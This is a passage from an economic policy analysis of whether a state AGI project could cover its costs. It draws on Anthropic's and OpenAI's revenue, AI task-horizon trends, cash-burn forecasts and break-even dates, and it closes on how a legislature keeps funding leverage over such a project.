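Anthropic's revenue figure for the end of 2024 is from the investment firm inter.capital, and those for the end of 2025 and April 2026 are from company statements collected by Willison (2026). The summer 2025 figure is four times the quarterly revenue Rijo reports, and the latest figure is from Sacra. OpenAI's April figure is from Neowin's *Anthropic's revenue run-rate surges to $30B, surpassing OpenAI*.

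The horizons of the two Claude models are from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of the tasks models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The horizon for the end of 2024 is a rough inference from GPT-5's, assuming horizons doubled every four to seven months.

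Between the summer of 2025 and the autumn of 2026, the horizon doubled about four times. With each doubling, Anthropic's revenue grew by a factor of about 1.9 and OpenAI's by about 1.4. The link between horizon and revenue may be weaker than these figures suggest, since any two quantities that grow this fast will be correlated, whatever the cause. Businesses were also learning to use agents over the same months, and would probably have bought more even if the models had stopped improving.

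The horizons themselves are uncertain. Cotra gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, partly because METR had few very long tasks. METR (2026) found that fitting other reasonable curves lowered the estimated horizons of recent models by up to 35%. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also describes these capabilities in its title as "getting harder to measure". The update includes much longer tasks, which should improve estimates at the top of the range.

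The estimated rate of growth is more reliable. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. An error as large as the usual difference between two people would move every horizon by a factor of 2.3, but none of the variations tested changed the doubling time by as much as 10%.

A doubling also needs to represent about the same increase in difficulty at each point on the scale. Fithian (2026) tested this in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, using 228 tasks and 26 models. Models found 30-minute tasks hardly more difficult than two-minute tasks, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. Outside that range, difficulty rose fairly steadily with each doubling. Nearly all the growth in the table comes after the 30-minute mark,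 so the comparison with revenue is mostly unaffected.

### Why coding agents brought the jump

Anthropic's annualised revenue more than tripled between the end of 2025 and early April 2026. Rolfes calls Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, the biggest reason for the company's growth. Brookhart, Huang and Patel (2026) also give it much of the credit in *Anthropic 3Q26 Profit Over $1B*.

According to inter.capital, Claude Code's own sales passed $1 billion a year in November 2025 and $2.5 billion by February 2026, a fairly small part of Anthropic's total, which was then about $19 billion a year. But many customers use Anthropic's models for programming through other companies' products or their own tools, and inter.capital describes software engineering as the largest single use.

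An example shows why sales can jump when a model gets moderately better. Suppose a task takes an engineer five hours at $100 an hour. An agent's attempt costs $30, and the engineer spends half an hour checking the result. If the attempt fails, the engineer does the whole task. The average cost is then

$30 + $50 + (chance of failure × $500)

If the agent succeeds one time in ten, the task costs $530 on average, compared with $500 without an agent. If it succeeds half the time, the average falls to $330. The agent starts to save money at a success rate of about one in six, so a customer who had no use for one model might buy a great deal of access to its successor.

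Programming suits this calculation because an engineer can check the result by running tests instead of reading every line. If checking took four hours instead of half an hour, as it might for a legal argument or a business plan, the agent would have to succeed more than 86% of the time to save money.

Automatic checks also help developers, who train models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and is rewarded when it succeeds. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) notes that this method is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. They did rate the newest models as borderline, up from clearly below the required standard a year earlier.

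In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard the institute expects of its employees. So Anthropic and OpenAI have reached about $130 billion of annualised sales with models that still fall short of AGI. The market could become much larger if similar gains spread to work that is harder to check, but success on long software tasks is weak evidence that they will.

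### What else decides how much a developer sells

Customers buy the best model available, so a model sells when it is better than the alternatives. Sacra reports that companies often use both Anthropic and OpenAI and move work between them when a new release changes which model does a job better. A 12-hour horizon was at or near the frontier in early 2026, but a new developer that reached it today would be selling to customers who already buy models that can do a week's work.

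Some customers leave for reasons unrelated to quality. Spellbook, which sells contract-review software, moved much of its spending to OpenAI after Anthropic launched a competing legal product, according to Sacra. A state project could avoid such conflicts by selling only model access, though it would give up the income from finished products. A few large buyers can also noticeably affect revenue, since five customers accounted for about a quarter of Anthropic's sales in the first nine months of 2026.

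Lower prices can increase revenue if customers respond strongly enough. Rolfes gives the example of Vercel, which resells models to software developers. In July 2026 the average price of a token on its platform fell by 13.6%, the number of tokens rose by 59%, and spending rose by 37%. But the cost of serving 59% more tokens may well have grown faster than revenue, so it isn't clear from these figures whether lower prices increase a model developer's profit.

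A developer also needs enough chips to meet demand. If serving customers costs 40% of revenue, every $10 billion of annual sales requires $4 billion of computing, or a little under 0.4 gigawatts. A state project could build an excellent model and still sell little access to it for a year or two while it waited for data centres.

### Estimating demand from wages

Another approach starts from what employers pay people to do the work. If models did 5% of $15 trillion of paid work, and employers paid a fifth of what the same work costs now, developers would take in

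5% × $15 trillion × ⅕ = $150 billion a year

The $15 trillion is about right for the United States alone. Berg and Ho's figures for the Manhattan Project imply a US GDP of about $30 trillion in 2025, and employees' pay and benefits usually make up a little over half of GDP. Wages without benefits would come to less. The worldwide figure is several times larger, but wages in most countries are lower, so employers there would pay less for the same work.

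The other two numbers are much less certain, and the result depends heavily on them.

| Share of US paid work done by models | Price: 1/20 of current cost | Price: 1/5 | Price: 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $7.5bn | $30bn | $75bn |
| 5% | $37.5bn | $150bn | $375bn |
| 20% | $150bn | $600bn | $1,500bn |

Models can do only work that is done on a computer. If that were 40% of all work, models would have to do an eighth of computer work to do 5% of all work, and half of it to do 20%.

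Charging a fifth of what the work costs now may be too much. At the prices of Anthropic's Fable 5.1, a programming job with two hundred requests costs about $30. If an engineer would take five hours and cost $500 in total, and the model succeeds half the time, the employer pays an average of $60 for each success, or 12% of the engineer's cost. Competition could lower that further.

Anthropic and OpenAI already sell almost as much as the $150 billion in the example, but this does not mean that models do nearly 5% of American work, because about a third of Anthropic's 2025 revenue came from abroad, many subscribers use the models for private purposes, and businesses give agents jobs they would never have paid a person to do. The wage bill is therefore a rough guide to demand. It will overstate sales if prices fall far below wages, and understate them if cheap models create a lot of new work.

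### The argument that AGI would pay for itself

Employers pay trillions of dollars a year for intellectual work, and would pay for an AGI that did it more cheaply. If the AGI cost much less to run than a worker's salary, its developer could charge well below that salary and still make a large profit. On this argument, almost any development cost would be small compared with the income.

If AGI did 20% of US paid work at a fifth of the current cost, it would bring in $600 billion a year. If serving customers took 40% of that, $360 billion would remain, more than twice the yearly cost of the crash programme. The project would cover its costs even if it had the market to itself for only part of the year, or shared it with one equally successful rival. Investors value Anthropic at around $1.5 trillion, according to Sacra. They presumably expect something similar, since its present profits could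 not justify that price.

The argument is sound about the value of the work, but a project has to build enough computing capacity before it can sell on that scale. In this example, serving customers would cost $240 billion a year, which pays for 22 gigawatts at $10.9 billion per gigawatt per year. Building that capacity would cost about $1.1 trillion, roughly 50% more than Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together plan to spend on capital projects in 2026. More efficient models would reduce the amount. Even so, a government might need the most outside money after it had built AGI.

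Competition could also pass most of the gain to customers. Suppose an hour of work costs an employer $100 and a model can do it for $5. A sole seller could charge $60 and keep $55. If three developers had equally good models, the price might fall to $8 and the profit to $3. Serving costs would then take about 63% of revenue, and a project with fixed costs of $35 billion would need $93 billion of sales to break even, compared with $38 billion if it were the sole seller. If a free model did the same work, customers would pay little more than the cost of running it. At a price of $5.50, serving costs would take 91% of revenue and the project would need $385 billion of sales to break even.

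Anthropic's results so far support Amodei's view that a few sellers can keep healthy margins, but they come from a market where the leading models differ enough for customers to pay a premium. AGI models from different developers might be more alike, since each would be good enough for most jobs. A project that reached AGI first would therefore earn much more than one that arrived a year later, which might earn very little.

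Costs would probably not stay the same, either. If the cost of matching a leading developer tripled each year, as Amodei says the industry's compute does, $35 billion would become $105 billion a year later, and break-even revenue would rise from $58 billion to $175 billion. A project could keep its costs down by not building the next model, but its sales would then depend on how quickly others overtook it. The argument that AGI pays for itself works best if a project can stop spending once it reaches AGI, but developers seem more likely to respond to AGI by spending more.

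### When the best use of a model is inside the project

A project might also gain more by using its model itself than by selling access to it. AI models can help with AI research, but chips that are serving customers are unavailable for that work. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as a plan to have AI improve AI, and notes the company's claim that it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do this.

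METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own contribution to research probably accounts for most of the increase (summarised in Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026). Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative from the published report, to avoid helping other developers.

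Suppose a project spends $35 billion a year on fixed costs, and its own models double the pace of its research. Without them, it would have to spend at least another $35 billion a year to get the same increase, and probably more, because doubling spending rarely doubles progress. That is close to the $41 billion a year that Anthropic would have left after the cost of serving customers if sales continued at their third-quarter rate and its margin were 60%. A developer can both use a model internally and sell access to it, but when chips are short, it has to choose between the two. The more useful its models are to its own researchers, the more progress it gives up with each sale.

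A private developer has to satisfy shareholders and lenders, but the managers of a state project might have orders to reach AGI before a rival country, and could reasonably decide to sell no model access for a year. The project could then have the most capable models in the world and no income from them, and the legislature would have to keep funding it.

### The level each project would need

How capable a project's models must be therefore depends on its fixed cost and on how the models compare with others on the market. The table combines the break-even revenues with the wage estimate and the growth in sales at Anthropic and OpenAI. The shares of paid work assume that the project charges a fifth of what the work costs now. If it charged a twentieth, the shares would be four times as large.

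| Project | Break-even revenue | Equivalent share of US paid work | Models that might earn it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follower | $2–9bn | 0.1–0.3% | Clearly better than the best free models, which in late 2026 probably means tasks of more than 10–20 hours |
| Match for a leading developer | $58–178bn | 2–6% | Level with the best, on tasks of about a week to three months |
| Crash programme at the Apollo rate | $275–413bn | 9–14% | Ahead of the rest, on tasks of a month to more than a year, in many fields besides software |

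The figure for a follower assumes that the frontier time horizon is 40 hours and doubles every 3.6 months, and that free models are three to seven months behind. A follower may also find buyers who care about something other than quality, such as support for a national language or control over where their data goes. But neither MiniMax nor Z.ai came close to even $2 billion in sales in 2025, so the difficulty for a project of this size is finding customers. A longer time horizon would help only if it put the project's models ahead of the free ones.

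For a project that matches a leading developer, the lower end needs no extrapolation, because Anthropic passed $58 billion of annualised revenue between May and July 2026. Its later models can handle week-long tasks. A state project with the same models, customers, prices and costs could plausibly break even without AGI. It would need many customers, since $58 billion is nearly half of Anthropic and OpenAI's current combined sales. At OpenAI's costs and a serving share of 60%, the project would need $178 billion in revenue to break even. If revenue grew by a factor of only 1.4 with each doubling of the task horizon, as OpenAI's has, its models would have to complete tasks that take a person about three months.

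The crash programme's range is much less reliable. The low end applies if revenue keeps growing as fast with capability as Anthropic's has, and the high end applies if it grows as slowly as OpenAI's. Both extrapolate from little more than a year of data on two companies to tasks far longer than METR has measured well. Demand for software work alone might not reach $275 billion, however long the tasks models could complete, so the models would also have to become reliable at work whose results are hard to check. Such models would be close to what most people mean by AGI. Even then, the project would break even only if it could serve enough customers before rivals offered the same thing for less.

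## How soon sales could cover the costs

Anthropic and OpenAI have both told investors when they expect to stop needing outside money. Anthropic came close to that point about two years earlier than it had forecast. OpenAI has postponed its date by only a year, but it now expects to use several times as much cash before then.

### The developers' own forecasts

In 2025 Anthropic expected to break even in 2028 (Smith, 2025, *OpenAI says it plans to report stunning annual losses through 2028*). It forecast using up cash equal to about a third of its revenue in 2026 and 9% in 2027. But by mid-2026 its operations were bringing in cash and it had made a quarterly operating profit. Its operating loss for the first nine months of that year was only about 4% of revenue.

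Anthropic had also used only about $10 billion of investors' money when it filed its prospectus. Mowshowitz notes that it had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion. Paying staff partly in shares and renting most of its computers helped limit how much it used.

OpenAI's forecasts have changed much more. The table shows how much cash it expected to use or generate each year, in billions of dollars. The first three forecasts are from The Decoder's *OpenAI adds $111 billion to its cash burn forecast*, and the latest is from Dina's *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’* (2026).

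| Year | Early 2025 | Autumn 2025 | Early 2026 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | −7 | −9 | −8 | – |
| 2026 | −8 | −17 | −25 | −45 |
| 2027 | −20 | −35 | −57 | −40 |
| 2028 | −11 | −47 | −85 | – |
| 2029 | +12 | −8 | −51 | – |
| 2030 | +41 | +38 | +39 | – |
| Total from 2025 to the last negative year | −46 | −116 | −226 | – |

Within a year, the expected total grew almost fivefold, while the surplus forecast for 2030 hardly changed. OpenAI kept that surplus in its forecasts by assuming a steeper recovery each time. In the early 2026 forecast, its cash flow has to improve by $90 billion between 2029 and 2030, which is a good reason to doubt the 2030 date.

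OpenAI has forecast its revenue much more accurately than its costs. It beat its 2025 revenue target by $100 million, and it now expects about $35 billion for 2026, up from the $30 billion it forecast at the start of the year. But it spent $34 billion in 2025, when it had expected to spend about $22 billion (Stan 2026, *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO*). Much of the excess evidently didn't require cash that year, since OpenAI's cash use was close to its forecast. However, its gross margin was 33% instead of the 46% it had aimed for, because it had to buy expensive computing capacity at short notice. Anthropic had the same problem in the third quarter of 2026.

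The December forecast looks alarming for 2026 but better for 2027. OpenAI expects to use $85 billion in cash over the two years together, compared with $82 billion in the early 2026 forecast. The new total depends on revenue tripling to about $105 billion in 2027. In early 2026, OpenAI expected only $62 billion for that year. If it earned $62 billion and its costs matched its current plan, it would use $83 billion in cash in 2027 alone.

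OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said in November 2025 that the company could break even if it wanted to. The audited accounts for that year show a loss even before research spending, so cutting research would not have been enough. Her claim is more plausible for later years. The December forecast has OpenAI's cash costs growing from $80 billion in 2026 to $145 billion in 2027, while revenue triples. If both kept growing at those rates, the company would generate cash in 2028. A date of 2030 for reaching that point therefore implies that OpenAI plans to increase spending faster, expects sales to grow more slowly, or both.

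### Why one total is $665 billion and another $278 billion

A table in a 2026 article by The Decoder shows that OpenAI expected to use $218 billion in cash from 2026 to 2029. The article opens with a "cumulative cash burn of $665 billion by 2030", but that is what OpenAI expected to spend on training and running models, before counting any income from customers. The Chinese business site Huxiu mistakes this spending plan for contracts, describing the $665 billion as compute that OpenAI has irrevocably agreed to buy (张 (2026), in *OpenAI的高增长，踩刹车了*).

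The $278 billion figure is a forecast of negative free cash flow from 2026 to 2030, so it already takes income into account. It comes from a July presentation that the Financial Times saw. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, notes that this improved on the roughly $305 billion OpenAI projected in May. But both forecasts are well above the one from early 2026, which comes to $179 billion for the same five years after subtracting the surplus expected in 2030.

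The July presentation also put spending on compute and infrastructure at about $856 billion and total revenue at $840 billion, according to Milwaukee Sun's *OpenAI sees cash burn nearing $280 billion by 2030*. If OpenAI paid the whole compute bill in cash, compute alone would cost slightly more than its total revenue. Staff, marketing and other expenses would account for the remaining $262 billion of the shortfall. Stan explains that partners finance much of the construction, so OpenAI's spending can rise while its forecast cash use falls.

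### The missing $20 billion of annualised revenue

In September 2026 the press reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue was $70 billion, but in October it turned out to be about $50 billion. According to Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, the higher figure was an attempt to count sales as Anthropic does, including the share that cloud partners keep.

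The partners' $20 billion was never available to pay OpenAI's costs. Even $50 billion is well above what OpenAI will take in this year.

| Measure of OpenAI's revenue | Amount |
|---|---|
| Annualised, with the partners' share | $70bn |
| Annualised at the end of September 2026, OpenAI's share only | $50bn |
| Third-quarter revenue × 4 | $40bn |
| OpenAI's forecast of actual revenue for 2026 | $35bn |

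A legislature that saw only the top figure could think a project was earning twice as much as it was.

OpenAI took in $22.4 billion in the first three quarters, so its forecast of $35 billion for the year leaves about $12.6 billion for the fourth. That is a rate of about $50 billion a year, the same as at the end of September. OpenAI may be forecasting cautiously, but its sales appear to have grown little during the autumn. To reach $105 billion in 2027, they would have to grow by about 32% every quarter, slightly more than their average rate in 2026.

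### Forecasts from outside the companies

Some outside forecasts from 2025 were too low. *AI 2027*, a scenario that the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, described unusually fast progress towards superhuman AI. It projected revenue of about $45 billion a year by late 2026 for its fictional leading developer, OpenBrain. Anthropic's annualised revenue had reached about $80 billion by the end of October, and OpenAI's was about $50 billion even without the partners' share. Sales have therefore grown faster than in the scenario, but this is little evidence of whether they will cover costs.

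Forecasts from 2026 are more cautious about profits. 张 judged in August that OpenAI was at least three or four years from break-even, which means 2029 or 2030 at the earliest. S&P expects the large technology companies' cash flow to recover at about the same time.

Share prices also reflect investors' forecasts. 张 calculates that a $1 trillion valuation, at 10 to 15 times sales, would require about $100 billion in revenue. OpenAI hopes to reach that revenue in 2027, but investors who pay such a multiple also assume that large profits will follow.

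### Reasons to expect a later date

Anthropic's quarterly sales growth fell from 144% in the second quarter of 2026 to 47% in the third. If growth kept shrinking by the same proportion each quarter, to about 15% and then 5%, sales would level off at around $84 billion a year. That would be less than half of what Anthropic needs to pay for the compute it has agreed to buy. But its annualised revenue had nearly reached that level by the end of October, so growth is probably not slowing that sharply.

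OpenAI's growth fell too, from 35.7% in the first quarter to 18% in the second, then recovered to nearly 50% in the third. Its operating loss grew each quarter. 张 gives losses of $9.3 billion and $12.3 billion for the first two quarters, and Dina reports about $13.5 billion for the third, including stock pay. The third-quarter loss is larger than all of Anthropic's operating losses since it was founded.

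OpenAI's consumer targets are especially demanding. In early 2026 it aimed for 2.75 billion weekly users and about $150 billion of consumer revenue by 2030, or $55 per user per year. It now has 1.2 billion weekly users, according to Sacra's *OpenAI*, and consumers bring in roughly $20 billion a year, or about $17 each. OpenAI would therefore have to more than double its users and earn three times as much from each of them. Its main subscription has cost $20 a month since February 2023, so advertising, more expensive subscriptions or new products would have to provide much of the increase.

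Prices for developers have fallen steeply. According to Sacra, GPT-4 cost $60 per million output tokens in March 2023, and GPT-6.1 Sol, a much better model, costs $10. Heavier use has made up for the lower prices so far, but it may not always.

Investors became more doubtful in the autumn of 2026. AI shares fell on the news of OpenAI's lower annualised revenue, Wheatley reported on 8 October in *AI stocks crumble on report that OpenAI's annualized revenue is much lower* (2026). Landymore writes that observers took the discrepancy as a sign that AI companies' business models were weaker than their leaders claimed. A larger fall followed on 5 November, when the Nasdaq Composite, a US share index with many technology companies, dropped 5.5%, leaving it about 12% below its October record, according to The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (2026). Reuters attributed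 the fall to worries about financing, returns on AI spending and political resistance to data centres.

The October fall in share prices was partly a reaction to an accounting difference. Lower prices make it harder for a developer to pay for years of losses, though they don't directly reduce its sales. OpenAI has given investors more time to join a funding round that it had already scaled back to $20 billion. It has no credit rating from the major agencies, so borrowing is expensive. Anthropic, whose losses are much smaller, completed its record share sale in November, and investors still value it at about $1.4 trillion.

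A state project could keep going through a fall in share prices if its legislature was willing to fund it. But if share prices fell because businesses were buying less AI, the project would lose sales too.

### Dates for a state project

When a state project could break even depends mostly on which customers it starts with and how fast its sales grow. Three growth rates cover most of the plausible range. The fastest is a tripling in one year, which OpenAI expects for its own sales in 2027. The middle rate is about 50% a year, based on OpenAI's sales forecasts of $105 billion for 2027 and $350 billion for 2030. The slowest is 30% a year, which allows for a much weaker market.

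A government that took over Anthropic would need about $200 billion in yearly sales to cover the company's compute contracts from late 2027 and its other costs. If the government also borrowed $1.4 trillion at 4% to buy the company, it would owe $56 billion a year in interest. Covering that too would take about $293 billion in yearly sales, assuming a 60% margin.

A sole seller that took over Anthropic and OpenAI would start with more sales but also inherit both companies' compute plans. Anthropic's compute contracts average $117 billion a year from late 2027 to 2030, and OpenAI's planned compute spending averages $171 billion a year. If compute took 58% of revenue, as it did at Anthropic in the third quarter, the seller would need about $500 billion a year in sales to cover both.

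| Yearly growth in sales | Anthropic, without the purchase price ($200bn) | Anthropic, with interest on the price ($293bn) | Sole seller, without compensation ($500bn) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threefold | August 2027 | December 2027 | Early 2028 |
| 50% | Spring 2029 | Spring 2030 | Mid-2030 |
| 30% | Autumn 2030 | Early 2032 | Mid-2032 |

The calculation starts from annualized third-quarter sales of $68 billion for Anthropic and $108 billion for the two companies together. It assumes that customers stay after the takeover and that the new owner doesn't add to the compute plans. On these assumptions, a takeover of Anthropic breaks even between 2027 and 2030, or by 2032 if sales also have to pay for the purchase.

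A sole seller's estimated break-even date ranges from 2028 to 2032. It could break even almost immediately if it needed only one research programme and could cancel or rent out the spare compute. Compensation would delay that date. The two companies are worth $2.65 trillion at their latest valuations, and 4% interest on that sum would be $106 billion a year. With that interest included, the sole seller would break even in 2033 at the slowest growth rate.

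A government that took over only OpenAI should expect to wait until at least 2030 for sales to cover costs, the date OpenAI itself gives. It would wait even longer for income if it bought only a small stake. Sacra reports that in July 2026 OpenAI was in early talks about giving the US government 5% of its shares. Those shares would bring in cash only if OpenAI paid dividends or the government sold them, and OpenAI is unlikely to pay dividends while it is still using up cash.

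A new entrant has to build data centres before it can sell model access, and Japan's Noetra and the European gigafactories expect to open theirs around two years after their funding programmes began. A project that started in 2027 might therefore sell its first competitive model in 2029 or 2030. Anthropic made its first quarterly operating profit about three years after releasing its first Claude model, while OpenAI expects to need about eight years from the launch of ChatGPT. Adding three to eight years would put the project's first operating profit between 2032 and 2038. Even 2038 may be optimistic, because Anthropic and OpenAI are the two most successful companies in the industry, and many entrants never break even.

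### The deficit before break-even

Suppose a new state project starts in 2027 and keeps 60% of its sales revenue after paying to serve customers. It starts selling in 2029, when its fixed costs reach $35 billion, the low end of what it would need to spend to match a leading developer. Fixed costs then rise by $5 billion a year, and sales grow quickly.

| Year | Fixed cost | Sales | Left after serving customers | Surplus or deficit | Total so far | Share of fixed cost from outside |
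|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 5 | 0 | 0 | −5 | −5 | 100% |
| 2028 | 15 | 0 | 0 | −15 | −20 | 100% |
| 2029 | 35 | 5 | 3 | −32 | −52 | 91% |
| 2030 | 40 | 15 | 9 | −31 | −83 | 78% |
| 2031 | 45 | 40 | 24 | −21 | −104 | 47% |
| 2032 | 50 | 75 | 45 | −5 | −109 | 10% |
| 2033 | 55 | 110 | 66 | +11 | −98 | 0% |

The project breaks even in 2033, after a total deficit of $109 billion. This deficit is between the $10 billion Anthropic used and the $278 billion OpenAI projected in July.

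If sales began a year later but grew in the same way, while costs rose as planned, the project would break even in 2034 with a total deficit of $164 billion. The delay would add $55 billion to the deficit because the project would be paying for a full research programme while it still had few customers. If the gross margin were 40% instead of 60%, the project would still be $11 billion short in 2033, and its total deficit would have reached $147 billion.

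The cash shortfall would be larger if the project bought its chips. Suppose $22 billion of the 2029 cost is the yearly charge for two gigawatts of computing capacity. Building that capacity would take about $100 billion, and the table would include only about a fifth of that by the end of 2029. The project would have needed about $130 billion in cash by then, rather than $52 billion.

### Who has control until then

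In this example, the project needs outside money for six years. If the legislature votes on the money each year, it has six chances to refuse, reduce the amount or attach conditions, but it would lose most of its leverage a year or more before the project broke even. In 2029 the project depends on the legislature for 91% of its fixed costs and would have to close if it got nothing. By 2032 it needs only 10%, and its managers could cut research by a tenth instead of accepting a condition they disliked.

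The project's contracts could weaken these votes earlier. If the project had agreed to rent $20 billion of compute a year for five years, a legislature that refused the grant in the second year would still face a bill for the remaining years. The legislature could avoid this by requiring its approval for contracts that run beyond the current grant.

A legislature could also give up its leverage at the start by granting the whole amount. Private investors made a similar choice with OpenAI, which raised $122 billion in March 2026 and is on track to spend it by 2028, according to Milwaukee Sun. That was enough for OpenAI to operate for about two years without new investors. Amazon kept more control by making $35 billion of its planned $50 billion investment in OpenAI conditional. A legislature could likewise commit the full $109 billion but release it in stages, for example after independent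 safety tests, though it would have to make the conditions hard for a later government to waive.

If the legislature let the project borrow, much of its control would pass to lenders. Borrowing all $109 billion at 4% would cost about $4.4 billion a year in interest, or 40% of the project's 2033 surplus. Lenders would care about repayment, not about how the project used its models. The legislature would keep its leverage only if it capped the debt below the expected deficit, so that the project needed its permission to borrow more.

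If the state took over an existing company, the legislature would have less time to set conditions on the project. The legislature would have most control when it voted on the purchase, because a company already close to break-even might never need another grant. Any conditions on how the project used its models, reported its income or spent its surplus would have to be in the law that approved the purchase.
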